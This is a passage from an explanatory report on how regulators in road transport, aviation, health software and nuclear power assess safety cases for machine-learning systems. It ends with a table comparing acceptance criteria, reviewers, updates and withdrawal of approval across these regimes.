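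The Netherlands proposed a different addition, an AI management system. Authorities would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing, changes and monitoring. The proposal is meant to spare companies and authorities special tests for AI products and a new approval for each model update. But D'Amour and colleagues found that networks from the same training process can behave differently, so an audit of the process cannot replace tests of the model that will run in the car.

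UN Regulation No. 156 may partly address how to regulate retrained components. It requires manufacturers to manage software updates and check whether a change affects an approved system. If authorities treated a retrained detector as a software update, the manufacturer would have to make that check after each retraining, but would still have to work out how many tests to repeat.

### Type approval and self-certification

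Under type approval, a carmaker submits its safety case to an authority and cannot sell the vehicle as an approved type until the authority accepts it. The European Union has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which included safety management and reporting on vehicles in use.

Members of the 1958 treaty recognise each other's approvals, so a company need not repeat the whole process in every country. When Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities also applied to those that receive an approval from elsewhere, Britain replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. A weak assessment in one country could therefore allow a vehicle onto the roads of another country whose experts had never examined the safety case.

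Not every country fits into one system. Australia belongs to the 1958 treaty but does not issue type approvals. China based its own rules on the draft global regulation but added more detailed provisions, so a safety case accepted in Europe may be only part of what a company needs in China. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a compulsory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026 and will apply it to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

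The United States voted for the global regulation, but the vote did not change American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of a new regulation. A member that decides it cannot must explain why in writing. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations. American vehicle standards must be objective, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement to present a convincing argument.

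Safety cases may still enter American practice through voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA began collecting comments on topics for new guidance, which may include chapters on safety management, safety cases and monitoring after release. The comment period runs until July 2027. Companies could ignore the guidance, but a clear description of a good safety case would help NHTSA, insurers and courts see what a company had left out.

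In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) in Congress, which would write safety cases into federal law. The bill would also expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objects that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely.

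The objection matters because a safety case can only inform a decision if someone outside the company reads it in time. A regulator who obtains the case after a crash can compare the company's claims with what happened and find out which risks the company knew about. The prospect of that review may deter careless claims, but the review comes too late to correct a mistake, such as a missing test for wheelchair users, before the vehicle goes on sale. Routine submission would help only if NHTSA also had enough qualified people to read the cases.

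### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The Act requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle will have a company legally responsible for how it drives. A separate licensed operator will oversee journeys in which nobody on board is responsible for the driving.

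The Act leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to later regulations. In 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case with their application. Britain's code of practice for trials also asks organisations to prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version. Outsiders can then look for missing hazards, as they could with Aurora's framework, but the shortened version may omit the results they need to check a claim.

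The government has been introducing the system in stages. In 2025 it asked for evidence on how to write the safety principles and announced that it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. It planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The pilots can provide evidence from British roads before wider use, but not enough to measure how often rare events such as deaths occur.

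The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they require, which a safety case cannot prevent. The penalties are heavier if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. Inspectors will have powers to investigate incidents, so a regulator would depend less on a company's own account of a crash than Californian officials did in the Cruise case.

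### Arguing from three properties in aviation

Aviation authorities still rely mainly on process standards, but American researchers have worked on a more flexible basis for approval. A group with members from the FAA, NASA and industry reduced the purpose of many detailed rules to three "overarching properties":

- Intent: the written description of the system's behaviour correctly and completely captures what people need from it.
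- Correctness: the finished system behaves as described in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

A developer can use whatever evidence suits the technology to argue that a system has these properties. In July 2026, American researchers used the properties to argue for the safety of a learned system that aligns an aircraft with the runway.

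For example, a network might estimate from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline, and its developers could require an error of at most 3 metres. To establish intent, they would have to show that this limit is tight enough for landing and that the description specifies which runway the network must measure from. If the runway weren't specified, the network could give an accurate distance from the centreline of a parallel runway and still meet its requirement.

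Showing correctness then depends on tests across different airports, approach angles, light and weather, which have the same limits as tests of a pedestrian detector. Testing only on clear runways would reveal little about performance on a runway with snow across its markings.

Innocuity is probably the hardest property to show for a neural network, because engineers cannot trace its weights to requirements. The same weights may help it recognise a runway and make it respond to a bright road beside the airport. Developers can search for such unwanted responses by altering images, and a separate monitor can compare the network's estimate with GPS. These measures reduce the risk but cannot rule out every unwanted response.

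The three properties therefore give the assessor clearer questions to ask, but they do not make the evidence easier to obtain. Publishing an argument also does not mean that a regulator has approved it. Authorities would have to decide how strong the evidence must be for each level of criticality.

### Clinical safety cases

England's health service has required safety cases for health software for years, under two linked standards. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that uses it. Both organisations must keep a hazard log and produce a clinical safety case report. Each must also have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who is responsible for the work.

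Separate safety cases from the manufacturer and the hospital are useful because a product can be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another. The maker of a network that detects diabetic eye disease might show that it works well with a particular camera. A hospital with an older camera would have to consider whether the result still applied, and what would happen to patients whose disease the network missed. But the clinical safety officers work for the organisations whose cases they approve, so the standards alone do not provide an independent reviewer.

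The standards predate the current use of machine learning and do not explain how to argue that training data are adequate. In *Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) asked companies that make medical products using machine learning how AMLAS compared with their own practice. They concluded that it was useful for healthcare but needed more guidance specific to the field. The review drew on manufacturers' views and did not measure whether AMLAS prevented harm to patients.

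In *Assuring the Safety of AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) studied the AI Clinician, a program that learned from hospital records to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With clinical experts, they defined four kinds of hazardous decision. The program recommended three of these less often than doctors had chosen them, and the difference for the fourth was not statistically significant.

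The team then changed the program's training to discourage the hazardous decisions. The new version made fewer of them with no loss in overall performance, so writing down the hazards had led to a safer model, at least on past records. However, those records may have lacked information that explained a doctor's choice, and no patient in the study received treatment based on the program's advice.

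### Nuclear safety cases

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has much stronger powers. Operators need a licence and the regulator's permission for certain important steps, and they must justify safety throughout the life of a site. They must also reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, rather than just meeting a fixed limit.

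The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation applies the same legal framework to AI as to other technology. For computer systems that matter to safety, it expects developers to show that they followed good engineering practice, and it expects a separate programme of checks to provide independent confidence in the finished system. Both requirements are harder to meet for a machine learning component.

In 2024 ONR published principles for AI jointly with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators. The three regulators recommend judging a system by how serious the consequences of its failure would be and how much it can do without human action. A program that suggests which pumps to inspect first would need less justification than one that could shut down a reactor's cooling. The operator can often limit the consequences by keeping a conventional protection system that works even if the AI fails,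 similar to a run-time monitor and fallback in an aircraft.

This cautious approach is easier to apply to a reactor than to a driverless taxi. A nuclear operator can leave AI out of the protection system and use it only for advice, but a driverless taxi has to recognise pedestrians, and no simpler instrument can yet do that.

### Conditions for accepting a case

The regimes differ in law and technology, but they address five similar problems. The table compares their answers.

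| Condition | UN Regulation No. 185 | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | English health software | British nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Limits that the organisation sets in its risk management plan | Risk as low as reasonably practicable |
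| Access to evidence | Safety case, audits, event reports and recorder data | Duties to provide information and powers of investigation | Maker's report goes to the organisation using the software | Inspectors can examine records and the site |
| Reviewer | Approval authority or its technical service | Government authority | Clinical safety officers in both organisations | Operator's independent reviewers and ONR |
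| Updates | Company checks whether the change affects the approval | Government can change the authorisation | Company reviews the safety case after a significant change | Operator grades each change by its importance to safety |
| Withdrawal | Authority can withdraw approval | Government can suspend or withdraw authorisation | Hospital can stop using the product | ONR can order operations to stop |

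The acceptance criterion has to be specific enough that a system could fail it. "As safe as a careful driver" can be tested only after the company states the driver's reaction time, the situations it will compare and the margin of error. The regulator should agree to these choices before seeing the results. Otherwise, a company whose car hits a pedestrian at 30 km/h could choose a driver model with a slower reaction time to meet the criterion.

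The evidence must be available to others besides the company that signs the safety case. Carmakers often buy major systems from suppliers, and Britain has considered how authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. One assessment could then cover several car models. But Britain also warned that the supplier and carmaker might withhold information from each other, and that their legal responsibilities could be unclear. For example, a carmaker choosing where to mount the cameras needs the supplier to disclose any known tendency of its detector to miss people at the edge of the image.

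Reviewers need to be independent and skilled, and few people so far have experience with both safety cases and machine learning. A clinical safety officer understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do but may not notice that developers reused the test data, while an expert on neural networks may notice the reuse but miss a clinical hazard. A small team with different skills is therefore more useful than a single reviewer, although it costs more and may need to repeat its review after every significant update.

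The regulator and the company can agree in advance which updates need a new assessment. A carmaker might be allowed to correct a screen display without asking the regulator, but have to repeat the pedestrian tests whenever it retrains the detector. If the new model also extends the service to roads without street lamps, the operating domain has changed, and the company should need new approval. The FDA approves similar plans for future changes to medical devices. Both approaches are weak if the company can keep retraining until one model passes by luck.

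Finally, the power to withdraw approval is more credible if the company and regulator have agreed what would trigger it. Suppose a safety case allows one injury crash per million kilometres, and the regulator will suspend the service after 16 or more in 10 million kilometres. If the true rate is at the limit, chance will trigger a suspension about 5 per cent of the time. If an update has doubled the rate, the regulator will detect it about 84 per cent of the time. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would cover 10 million kilometres in 50 days, but at the doubled rate about 20 injury crashes would occur in that time. The regulator therefore also needs the power to act on a single crash that disproves a central claim in the safety case.
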